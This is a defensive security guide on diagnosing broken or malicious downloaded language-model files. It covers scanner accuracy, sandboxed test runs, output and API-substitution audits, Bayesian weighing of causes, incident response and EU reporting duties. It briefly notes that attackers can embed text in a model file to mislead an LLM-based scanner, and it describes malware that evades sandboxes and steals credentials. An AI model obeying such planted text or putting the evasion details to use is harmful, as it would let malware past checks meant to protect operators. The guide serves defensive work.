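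If an attacker hid a program in the lowest bits of the weights without encrypting or compressing it, an investigator who extracts and joins those bits might be able to compress them. This is because programs contain repeated instructions and readable text. But the investigator would have to guess which tensors the attacker used and in what order. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy is more reliable.

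Quantised files make the statistics harder to interpret. In many formats, the small integers use most of their range, much more than bf16 exponents do, so genuine weights may barely compress. Eight-bit floating-point formats are an exception because they still have exponents. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* cites savings of up to 26.9% for them. An operator would need a separate baseline for each format, ideally from the same model with the same settings.

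### How well do scanners work?

Most model scanners read the instructions in a pickle file to see which functions it imports. ModelScan has a list of dangerous functions, Fickling has a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. These tools don't execute the file, so they are fast and fairly safe. But the same function can rebuild a model or help an attacker. For example, harmless image-recognition models in the YOLO family use Python's `getattr` function to find parts of the network, and scanners flag them for it.

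Qin and colleagues tested a new scanner, DITTO, which simulates a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then extracts the relevant steps and uses a language model to check whether they look like normal loading. The researchers compared it with three older scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. Ali and Case tested several tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files from an earlier project, *PickleBall* (2025).

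| Tool | Missed, of 84 (Ali and Case) | False alarms, of 252 (Ali and Case) | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelShield, which runs the model | 37 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

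Qin and colleagues calculated their percentages only for files that a scanner could finish reading. ModelScan failed to finish more than a fifth of the files, so its coverage was worse than its error rates suggest.

Ali and Case report that Fickling couldn't read PyTorch archives, while Qin and colleagues got results for 98.9% of their files, even though nearly all the malicious files in the second test came from the first collection. Different versions or settings may explain this. Both studies found that Fickling flagged almost every harmless file, which makes its warnings nearly useless with those settings. *PickleBall* reported no false alarms for ModelScan on the collection where Ali and Case later counted 16.

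DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. The figures in the table are for a DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it classified every file correctly. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but Qin and colleagues describe that test as preliminary.

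The details of ModelShield's 37 misses make them less alarming. In 23 cases, the code ran but only did things the system doesn't count as harmful, such as printing a message. Other files needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, or contained mistakes that stopped them from working. One file was harmless but mislabeled. Still, a model that can print a message while loading could run something worse after a small change.

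Malicious models are so rare that most alarms are false. Ali and Case ran the static scanners, which don't execute the model, on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight, about one in 70, were malicious. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce around 70 false alarms in 10,000 models.

A clean scan isn't conclusive either. Of 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These models can't be used to measure ModelShield's own detection rate, because it found all of them. In the 10,000-model sample, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models.

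Hugging Face's labels have these problems too. In their survey of popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 files labelled "unsafe", but manual inspection showed that all were harmless. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the site labelled malicious test files "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their format.

Scanners are particularly weak at checking custom model code. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan, ModelAudit and the antivirus program ClamAV on their collection, and none flagged any of the Python code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because the tools mainly examine model files.

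General-purpose code checkers, by contrast, raise many false alarms. One of them, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, an ordinary way to check for programming errors. YARA, a tool that searches for known malware patterns, found matches in 7% of the repositories. About 83% of those matches were for a file format used in 3D design.

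## What does a test run show, and how should the evidence be weighed?

Running the model can help show whether a full-sized file of plausible numbers still works as a language model, and whether the serving software is at fault. File checks can't always answer these questions. Running the model can also start a malicious payload, so the operator should use a machine that can be wiped afterwards.

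### A run on a disposable machine

The safest place to run the test is a spare computer or a fresh virtual machine, which simulates a complete computer. A container offers weaker protection, and one version of the `qwen2-tiny` malware included a script for escaping from one. The operator copies the model's files onto the machine, disconnects it from every network, and records its running processes, scheduled tasks and file hashes.

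The first load should have `trust_remote_code` off and PyTorch's restricted reader on. Isolation still matters, because the flaw CVE-2026-4372 let a configuration file run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. If the model won't load without its custom code, the operator can read that code and try again with `trust_remote_code` on. After sending some prompts, the operator leaves the machine idle for a few hours, compares its state with the earlier record, and then wipes the machine.

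The test machine should hold no credentials, including saved passwords, access tokens and secrets in environment variables. According to ThreatRoundup, the payload in the fake Llama model of November 2026 read the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process. It also looked for an access token from Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Production servers often hold such secrets, so they are a poor place to run the test.

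Disconnecting the test machine from the network prevents theft but can also hide an attack. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public website, so it would have received none on an isolated machine. An experienced analyst can add a fake server that records requests and sends harmless replies.

### Why a quiet run proves little

Some malware does nothing unless the conditions are right. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) analyses a Linux backdoor whose recent versions can serve fake models to Ollama servers and plant a mining library there. The backdoor exits at once unless someone starts it with a list of other programs to protect. A public sandbox, which runs suspicious files and watches them, started it without the list and gave it a threat score of 1 out of 10. The backdoor also exits if it detects a debugger. Claw Times reports that the fake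 Privacy Filter's malware also checked for virtual machines, sandboxes and debuggers.

Other payloads need a particular operating system, a trigger phrase or, as with the Mir2k models, a later change to the files.

In Ali and Case's test, ModelShield missed 37 of 84 malicious files and raised no alarms on 252 harmless ones. A malicious file therefore had a 44% chance of passing without an alarm, compared with about 100% for a harmless one, so a run without an alarm reduces the odds of malware by a factor of only 2.3, roughly. An alarm is much stronger evidence. With no false alarms in 252 files, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1.2%, in which case an alarm would raise the odds at least 47-fold.

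These figures depend on what the observer counts as suspicious. In 23 files, the code ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful. An operator who noticed those too would have missed only 14 files, and a quiet run would then reduce the odds sixfold. Most of the files were also not written to evade this test, whereas a careful attacker's would be.

### Testing the output

Cross-entropy on a fixed text is a good starting point because it bypasses the sampling settings. The operator feeds the model a page or two of ordinary prose and averages its loss per token. A working copy of Qwen2-0.5B should score about 2.6 to 2.9 nats, while a uniform guess over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens scores $\ln V$, or 11.93. The gap is so wide that a short text is enough. If the losses on single tokens vary by about 3 nats, an average over 100 tokens is accurate to roughly 0.3.

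| Cross-entropy of Qwen2-0.5B | Cause it supports |
|---|---|
| About 2.5 to 3 nats | A serving fault outside the network, such as a bad sampling setting or chat template |
| Well above 3 but below 11 | Partial damage, from an accident or sabotage |
| About 12 | Weights that are random or never loaded, from an accident, sabotage or a decoy |
| Far above 12 | Corrupted weights, a faulty kernel or the wrong tokenizer |

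The operator can check for a wrong tokenizer by converting the text with a known-good tokenizer and feeding the token ids directly to the network. If the loss returns to normal, the original tokenizer was at fault, whether by accident or through tampering.

If a trusted copy of the model is available, a more sensitive test is to give both copies the same text and compare their token probabilities at each position. Small differences are normal. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights in Transformers and five other programs. For most combinations, the logarithm of the top token's probability typically differed by less than 0.01, or about 1% of the probability itself. A much larger difference is evidence of altered weights or a serving fault, but doesn't show which.

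Swapping the files and the software can separate those two explanations. The operator runs the suspect files in a second runtime, and runs known-good files in the suspect one:

| Suspect files in a second runtime | Known-good files in the suspect runtime | Cause supported |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nonsense | Serving fault, or faulty hardware if the second runtime was on another machine |
| Nonsense | Normal | Bad files, from an accident, sabotage or a decoy |
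| Normal | Normal | A fault that comes and goes, or affects only this model in this runtime |
| Nonsense | Nonsense | A shared setting or component, or two separate faults |

The known-good files should be a trusted copy of the same model if possible, because a serving bug may affect only one architecture. The two runtimes should share as little code as possible. Comparing Transformers with vLLM is less informative when vLLM uses Transformers to run the model. Converting the files for the second runtime can introduce a new fault, so a test that needs no conversion is better.

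Runtimes that work properly can produce different text from the same model. Pape and colleagues used greedy decoding and gave every runtime the same prompts, but on one set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's output in Ollama diverged from its answer in Transformers as early as the 12th token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Ollama had added an extra start token to the prompt and, by default, penalised repeated words. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 percentage points in one test, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7 points in another.

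These are large differences for a researcher comparing models, but a model that returned random tokens would solve almost none of the problems. The operator should therefore look for a change from nonsense to coherent text, even if the wording differs between runtimes. Using the same template, start token and sampling settings in both runtimes removes the most common differences.

A few prompts are enough to reveal a fault that makes every reply nonsense, but not one that is rare. If 1% of requests fail at random, an operator who sends 20 prompts has an 82% chance of missing the fault. The operator needs to send about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

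### Watching the machine

Output tests can't show whether a payload is present, so the operator also needs to watch what the machine does during the test. Legitimate libraries also start processes, write temporary files and sometimes try to contact the internet, so loading a known-good model in the same setup provides a baseline for comparison.

New processes are the easiest evidence to interpret. Loading a model seldom requires a command shell, and a neural network doesn't need code that lists users or reads login keys. In May 2026, halaali198 caught a malicious model this way. Loading it could run shell commands, gather information about the computer and its user, collect environment variables and contact an outside server. Process names are unreliable because malware can imitate them. The backdoor that Rogue Authority analysed names itself by adding a letter to the name of a program that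 is already running, so on the test machine it appeared as `bwrapd`, after `bwrap`. The program's location and the process that started it are more informative.

Connection attempts are suspicious when all the model's files are already on the machine. But a harmless library may check for a newer version, so the operator should look at where the connection goes and what data it sends. Even a connection to Hugging Face can be an attack if it uploads data, as the fake Llama model's payload did.

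File changes can reveal malware that has already stopped running. The fake Llama model's code left hidden files in the temporary folder `/tmp`. The Linux backdoor set up scheduled tasks and a system service, and added a line to every Python script in the user's home folder. Malware with full control of a machine can hide such changes from programs on it, so the operator should shut the machine down and use another computer to compare its disk with the original.

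A model waiting for a request uses memory on the graphics processor but does almost no calculation. Once any initial setup has finished, sustained load with no requests therefore suggests a miner. The idle period matters because some malware, including Mir2k's trojan, mines only when nobody is using the computer. Miners can also use the main processor, so the operator should check both.

### Is a rented model the one it claims to be?

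An operator may also pay another company to run a model and receive only text through an API. The operator can't inspect the files or the machine, but can test whether the replies plausibly came from the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this kind of *auditing* as a statistical test, which starts from the assumption that the provider is honest. The test can wrongly flag an honest provider (a false positive) or miss a substitution (a false negative).

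Providers can make this harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise the test and treat it differently. The method compares each API reply with many from a local copy of the model. If the provider is honest, the API's reply should be equally likely to fall at any rank among them.

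Honest providers differ in their settings, which can look like substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate the two. They run each reply through a local copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising it is:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log of the probability the local copy gives to token $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, which is the expected value of $s_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The method chooses the temperature $T$ that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero, which corrects for most differences in settings. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would usually produce.

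Random tokens would stand out on this measure. If each of 30 tokens is 10 nats more surprising than expected, and the standard deviation is 1.5 nats per token, the score is about 37.

The researchers tested 26 ordinary endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) that they had classified as honest, using 200 requests per audit. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did worst on an older release of the same model on the developer's own platform, detecting it at most 7% of the time in long replies. With the same allowance for honest settings, the rank-based test and another established method detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main short-reply tests.

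A provider can trigger an alarm without substituting a model. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The method can also miss rare faults. If 1% of requests returned random tokens, 200 requests would produce about two such replies, while the alarm threshold in the experiments was between five and eight.

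A provider that cooperates makes a more precise test possible. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues introduced one in *DiFR* (2025). Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total. If the provider reveals the seed that generates the noise, an auditor can repeat the choice on a trusted copy and measure any disagreement:

$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

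The provider returned token $t^*$, while the trusted copy would have chosen $\hat t$. Their logits are $\ell$ and their noise values are $g$. If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with an open model's weights can run the test without knowing the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With about 300 tokens and false alarms limited to 1%, the test could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original with a separation score above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring cross-entropy alone took five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, and a dishonest provider could defeat that check by adjusting the temperature until the average cross-entropy looked normal.

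The method was less reliable at detecting rare sampling errors. The researchers simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the top few candidates. The standard test found the bug in Llama 3.1 8B, but missed its mildest form in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when the bug-free runs used for comparison came from several kinds of hardware. Giving more weight to rare, large disagreements restored good performance.

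An audit of real services shows why such checks are useful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to special prompts with those of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers chose popular resellers and don't extend the result to others. They also caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a difference in performance doesn't reveal its cause.

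### Evidence for and against the four causes

The table combines the file checks with the test run. Each entry shows how a finding affects one cause compared with the others.

| Evidence | Accident | Serving fault | Sabotage | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens in every reply | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Gibberish only after a certain phrase | Against | Weakly for | Strongly for | Against |
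| Same files work in another runtime | Against | Strongly for | Against, unless the attack was on the server | Against |
| Known-good files fail in the same runtime | Against | Strongly for | Against, unless the attack was on the server | Against |
| Local file differs from the published hash | For | Against | For | Against |
| File far too small for its configuration | Weakly for | Against | Against | Strongly for |
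| Custom code for a standard architecture | Against | Against | Weakly for | Strongly for |
| Account only a few days old | Against | Against | For | Strongly for |
| Unexplained process, upload or GPU load | Against | Against | Against | Strongly for |
| Quiet isolated run | Weakly for | Weakly for | Weakly for | Weakly against |

The last two rows apply to any payload, so a working model that carries malware would produce the same host evidence as a decoy. A server compromised before the model arrived would also show it, which is another reason to test on a clean machine.

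### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change the odds between two causes, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The odds of $A$ against $B$ after seeing evidence $E$ are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely $E$ is under $A$ than under $B$. A finding that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks.

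Nobody has measured most of the probabilities an operator would need, so the numbers below are assumptions. They begin with 1,000 imaginary cases in which a downloaded model doesn't work. "Accident" includes loading a genuine test model by mistake.

| Assumption | Accident | Serving fault | Sabotage | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 | 400 | 585 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of random tokens | 20% | 10% | 40% | 15% |

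Accidents and decoys both tend to cause load errors instead of random tokens, so the chance of random tokens is similar for each. Seeing random tokens multiplies the odds of a decoy over an accident by 15/20, or 0.75, which lowers them only slightly, from 1:40 to about 1:53.

An operator downloads a model from a well-known developer. The weights are in safetensors format and the repository has no custom code, but the local file doesn't match the hash published for that revision.

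| Evidence | Accident | Serving fault | Sabotage | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known publisher, safetensors, no custom code | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Local file doesn't match the hash | 30% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| **Probability after all the evidence** | **96.7%** | **2.4%** | **1.0%** | **Under 0.01%** |

For an accident, the calculation is 400 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 12. The other three causes come to about 0.29, 0.12 and almost nothing, so an accident accounts for 12 of the total 12.41. A decoy is very unlikely because its files would normally match the hashes on its own page, and because this repository has no obvious way to run code.

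The publisher's name deserves this much weight only if the account is genuine. Unit 42 showed that attackers can register abandoned names, so a recently created account should count as new even if its name is old.

The second operator finds a supposed Qwen2 model from an account created a few days ago. The weight file is thousands of times too small for its configuration, and the repository includes custom code even though Transformers already supports Qwen2.

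| Evidence | Accident | Serving fault | Sabotage | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account a few days old | 2% | 2% | 20% | 70% |
| File far too small | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Custom code for a standard architecture | 2% | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| **Probability after all the evidence** | **0.2%** | **Under 0.1%** | **Under 0.1%** | **99.8%** |

The 2% figure for custom code is close to what Siddiq and colleagues found, which was that 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories contain it. The other figures are guesses based on the published cases.

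The account's age and the file's size each multiply the odds of a decoy over an accident by 35, and the custom code multiplies them by 25. Together they raise the odds about 30,000-fold, while the random tokens lower them by a quarter. Ignoring the random tokens would raise the probability of a decoy from 99.77% to 99.81%. In the known publisher's case, it would lower the probability of an accident from 96.7% to 94.9%.

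No published report describes a decoy that returned random tokens, so the assumed 15% could be badly wrong. The conclusion would be the same, though, if the true figure were 5% or 80%. In the new account's case, the odds in favor of a decoy would be about 190 to 1 at 5% and about 3,100 to 1 at 80%.

A more serious weakness is that multiplying the findings assumes they are independent for any given cause. A student with a new account may upload a tiny experimental model with custom code, so the three findings could often occur together innocently. The calculation puts the chance of this combination among accidents at 8 in a million. If the real chance were 1 in 1,000, the probability of a decoy would fall from 99.8% to about 82%.

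### How common are malicious models?

The starting odds are hard to estimate because the available counts measure different things. Düzgün found about one malicious model in 45,000 GGUF repositories, while Ali and Case's sample had one in 1,250. Neither figure is the share of decoys among models that fail.

Suppose that one download in 100 fails by accident and that every malicious model is a decoy. If one model in 45,000 were malicious, there would be one decoy for every 450 accidental failures. If one in 1,250 were malicious, there would be one for every 12 or 13. The assumed odds of 1 in 40 fall between these estimates, but this doesn't show that the odds are correct.

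A count of malicious repositories also doesn't show how often people download them. A malicious repository such as `qwen2-tiny` can attract thousands of downloads, while many harmless ones have hardly any. An operator who downloads only from established developers faces a much lower risk than one who tries new uploads from the trending list. Scans miss repositories that the site has already removed. *Models Are Codes* (2024) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of malicious code in shared models.

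### When is the cause undetermined?

An operator should call the cause undetermined when reasonable changes to the assumptions would change the answer. For the new account, using both the higher chance of an innocent combination and the lower estimate of one decoy per 450 accidents would reduce the probability of a decoy to about 29%. Reading the custom code would probably settle the question, because a hidden download command is far more informative than the age of an account. If the repository has disappeared and the operator kept no copy, the cause may remain uncertain, but a 29% chance of malware is still a reason to treat the machine as compromised.

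The cause can also become uncertain when the publisher is known. Suppose a comparison with a good copy shows only three changed bits, all the highest exponent bits of important weights. If that pattern is 100 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident, the probability of each cause becomes about 49%. The factor of 100 is doubtful, since memory faults aren't always independent. Access logs or a memory test might distinguish sabotage from an accident, but further study of the weights probably wouldn't.

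A verdict can be partial. If the same files fail in two unrelated runtimes on different machines, and known-good files work in both, the operator can rule out a serving fault without knowing who or what changed the files. A report that states this finding and lists the missing evidence is more accurate than one that presents the most likely cause as fact.

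## What happens to an operator who serves such a model, and what should they do?

Random tokens harm the people and programs that rely on the model's output, while malicious code in the model file harms the machine that loaded it and whatever that machine can reach. Switching the model off stops the bad output, but any backdoor stays open and any stolen password remains compromised.

### Harm from bad output

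A person who receives random tokens can see that the answer is useless, but a program may have no check for it. If the program expects a structured format such as JSON, it will normally fail to read the reply, and the damage depends on how its developer handled that failure. A program that retries three times makes the server generate four useless replies instead of one. A moderation system that approves a post whenever it can't read the model's reply will approve every post.

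In an agent, random tokens almost never form a valid tool call, the structured message with which a model asks to run a command or use a service. The agent usually stops with an error or keeps asking. Constrained decoding removes this protection. A server that uses it allows only tokens that fit the required format. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens at some step, the server gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

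$$q'_i = \frac{q_i}{\sum_{j\in A} q_j} \qquad \text{for } i \in A$$

A network with random weights gives all the allowed tokens nearly the same probability, so the server produces a well-formed tool call with random contents. This is less safe than a malformed call, because an agent with five tools would choose among them more or less at random, and one of them may delete files.

Evaluations can go wrong without raising an error too. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of four options gives a random network a score near 25%, so the operator may record a broken model as a weak one. If the broken model grades other models' answers, their scores become noise.

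### Replies that run to the limit

A server ends a reply when the model produces a stop token or when the reply reaches a length limit. If all $V$ tokens are equally likely and one of them is the stop token, the chance of generating $n$ tokens without stopping is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/V}$$

For Qwen2's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a limit of 4,096, this is 97.3%. The average length of a reply is

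$$V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^n\right] \approx 4{,}041 \text{ tokens}$$

The table compares this with a normal reply of 300 tokens, assuming that the server generates 50 tokens per second for each request and that a million tokens cost $1.

| | Normal reply | Random tokens, limit of 4,096 | Random tokens, limit of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that reach the limit | Few | 97.3% | 80.6% |
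| Average length in tokens | 300 | 4,041 | About 29,500 |
| Time per reply | 6 seconds | 81 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Cost of a million replies | $300 | $4,041 | About $29,500 |

The longer replies also crowd out other requests. The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. At two requests per second, a healthy server handles 12 at once, while the broken one would need to handle 162. If it has room for 64, the rest wait in a queue that keeps growing, and requests to other models on the same hardware may time out.

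These figures apply to nearly uniform noise. With two stop tokens, the share of replies that reach the 4,096-token limit falls to 94.8%. A damaged model that assigns too much probability to its stop token returns empty replies, which cost almost nothing to serve, while one stuck in a loop may never produce a stop token.

Long replies are a particular problem for an operator who saves them as training data. If 1% of replies are random and the rest are normal, the random ones make up about 12% of the saved tokens, because each is 13.5 times as long as a normal reply. The operator should find out when the fault began and remove everything the model wrote after that from the training data.

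The same excess length can serve as a simple alarm, because many servers record why each reply ended. If 5% of healthy replies reach the length limit, the chance of five in a row doing so is about 1 in 3 million, unless the requests have something in common.

### What a payload can reach

A model server needs access to other systems, and code that runs inside the server process can usually use that access.

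| What the server holds | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| An access token for a model-sharing site | Download private models, or publish altered ones if the token allows it |
| Cloud keys and database passwords | Copy stored data, or rent machines at the operator's expense |
| A Kubernetes token | Inspect or start other containers, depending on its permissions |
| SSH keys, which administrators use to log in remotely | Move to other machines |
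| Users' prompts and replies | Read personal or confidential information |
| A model cache or shared storage | Steal private weights, or alter files that other servers will load |
| Graphics processors | Mine cryptocurrency |

SiliconANGLE adds source code and proprietary datasets to the list of what an attacker could steal. According to ThreatRoundup, the second fake model that JFrog found in November 2026 searched for the settings of the data stores Postgres and Redis and the messaging system NATS. Those settings often include passwords, so a compromised model server can expose data stored elsewhere.

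Mining does the least lasting damage, but it can still be expensive. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, a server with eight graphics processors costs $384 a day to rent. An attacker who fully occupies it takes nearly all of that value and slows replies to users. A reverse shell is more serious because the attacker can come back and choose a new target.

On a personal computer, attackers usually want browser data most. Mir2k's trojan read saved passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, although Cornelißen notes that it couldn't read entries protected by Chrome's newer app-bound encryption. Operators with an up-to-date browser should still change their passwords, because the malware behind the fake Privacy Filter contained code to extract the app-bound key, according to HiddenLayer. That malware also took session cookies, which can let an attacker into an account without a password or a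 second login step.

### The first hours

Isolating and rebuilding a server costs money, and most broken models are accidents. Suppose that isolation and rebuilding cost $C$, and that leaving a compromised machine in service would cost a further $L$. Isolation is then worthwhile when

$$P(\text{payload ran}) > \frac{C}{L}$$

If $C$ is $5,000 and $L$ is $500,000, the threshold is 1%. The supposed Qwen2 model from a days-old account is far above it, even under the assumptions that reduced the probability of a decoy to 29%. The known publisher's safetensors model with a mismatched hash is far below it, so the operator can take that model out of service and download it again. For anything above the threshold, the order of the steps matters:

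1. Withdraw the model from traffic. The operator sends requests to the previous model on other machines and stops every server that loaded the same files. Automatic scaling should be off, because it could load the model on new machines or delete an old machine along with the evidence.

2. Isolate the host. The operator blocks its connections at the cloud firewall or network switch but leaves it running, since a shutdown erases the list of running processes and open connections. Ending a suspicious process is also risky. Mir2k's trojan marks its own process as critical to the system, so Windows crashes when someone stops it.

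3. Preserve the files and logs. Memory comes first, then the disk. The operator also needs the model files, the exact revision, the server's settings and the versions of its software. The repository may disappear at any time, so a link to it is not enough. Even if the cause turns out to be a flipped bit and no malware is present, a restart would destroy the evidence.

4. Establish whether foreign code ran. The first thing to find out is whether it could have: whether custom model code was on, whether the server read a pickle file without the restricted reader, and whether anyone ran a script from the repository. The operator should also check for an old version of Transformers with the optional `kernels` package, the combination behind CVE-2026-4372. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes that package as common on systems with graphics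 processors. Then come the logs, starting with those that other machines recorded.

5. Rotate credentials from a clean machine. This means cancelling every password, key and token that the host could read, and issuing new ones. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so the operator should end those too. Tokens that can publish models or manage cloud accounts come first. Nobody should log in to anything from the suspect host, because the malware could capture the new credentials.

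6. Rebuild the host from a clean system image. HiddenLayer recommends this over trying to remove the malware. A backup made after the model first loaded may contain the malware as well.

7. Replace the model with a copy from a verified source, and test it before it receives traffic.

The fourth step often gives no clear answer. HiddenLayer found that the fake Privacy Filter's malware tried to disable Windows event tracing, which security software uses to observe programs. It also launched its final program through a scheduled task and deleted the task about two seconds later, so an investigator checking scheduled tasks the next day would not have found it. If foreign code could have run and the logs can't rule it out, the operator should assume that it did. Changing a few dozen keys unnecessarily is a nuisance, but an attacker can use a working key for months.

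Network records are harder for malware to alter if a separate device keeps them. HiddenLayer advises blocking the campaign's known addresses and searching past traffic for them, which can reveal other infected machines. The search has to be more specific when the malware used an ordinary service. The fake Llama model, for example, sent stolen data to Hugging Face, so an investigator would need to separate uploads from downloads.

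The operator should also search other machines for the model. Düzgün published file hashes for the five malicious GGUF models, which can identify renamed copies. Cornelißen suggests checking servers, model caches and internal registries, and lists traces that the attacks could leave on Windows, including a folder named `ollie`. For the models that targeted coding agents, the operator may be able to tell from the agents' command logs whether an agent ran the script.

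### Copies that outlive a takedown

Disabling a repository stops new downloads from that address but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. After Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF models, one of the files was still available from Ollama. Cornelißen identified it from the hash in Ollama's listing, without downloading the model.

In the `qwen2-tiny` campaign, too, Hugging Face blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account, `htt0118`, was still available when Antipov reported on the campaign on 31 October. By then, the attacker had published 19 new repositories after the first takedown. An operator who blocks only the original name could therefore download the same malware again from another repository.

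Deleting the online repository also leaves copies inside the operator's own systems. A download normally goes into a local cache, and from there may reach container images, backups and shared storage. A hash search finds only exact copies, so it misses converted or quantised versions. Conversion may remove a program hidden after the last tensor but keep the poisoned chat template. The operator therefore needs to trace what colleagues made from the model as well as where they copied it.

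Removing a miner may similarly leave the machine compromised. Some versions of the `qwen2-tiny` malware also opened a reverse shell, and Antipov warns that a backdoor may remain after the miner is gone. An administrator is most likely to notice the miner because it uses so much computing power. Once it is removed, the machine looks healthy, but the attacker may still have access and a copy of the machine's credentials.

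### Who has to report what?

Random output on its own rarely creates a legal duty to report. A payload often does, because people put personal information in prompts. In the European Union, several laws can apply to one incident:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's main privacy law | The controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, to the data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
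| GDPR | A processor, which handles data for a controller, to that controller | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | The controller, to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 |
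| NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Organisations that it covers, in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | Significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 |

Under GDPR, a company that runs a chatbot for its own customers is normally a controller. If it runs the model for another business, it is probably a processor and has to tell that business about a breach. The 72-hour deadline for controllers to report a breach includes weekends, so a controller that becomes aware of one at 6 p.m. on a Friday has until 6 p.m. on Monday. It can send information in stages, which helps when the cause is still uncertain. It must also keep an internal record of breaches that it doesn't have to report.

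The Cyber Resilience Act covers fewer operators. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other obligations follow on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that manufacturers must report. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must, but the Commission's narrower description fits the law better. After the first two notifications, a manufacturer must submit a final report within 14 days after a fix for the vulnerability becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

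Whether an operator counts as a manufacturer depends mainly on what its users receive. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that the act covers software users download or install, and usually not software they only access remotely. An operator that offers a model through a website or API is therefore normally not covered. A company that sells a desktop program with a GGUF file inside probably is. An installed app that relies on the company's own model server is a less clear case, because the act treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it.

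Free models often fall outside the rules for manufacturers too. Under the guidance, someone who supplies open-source software free of charge generally hasn't placed it on the market, though making money from it in other ways can change this. Organisations that support open-source projects may still have duties as "stewards", and TechTarget lists them among those who must report. TechTarget's description of severe incidents covers malicious code introduced into a product or run in it, which would fit a program shipped with one of Mir2k's files.

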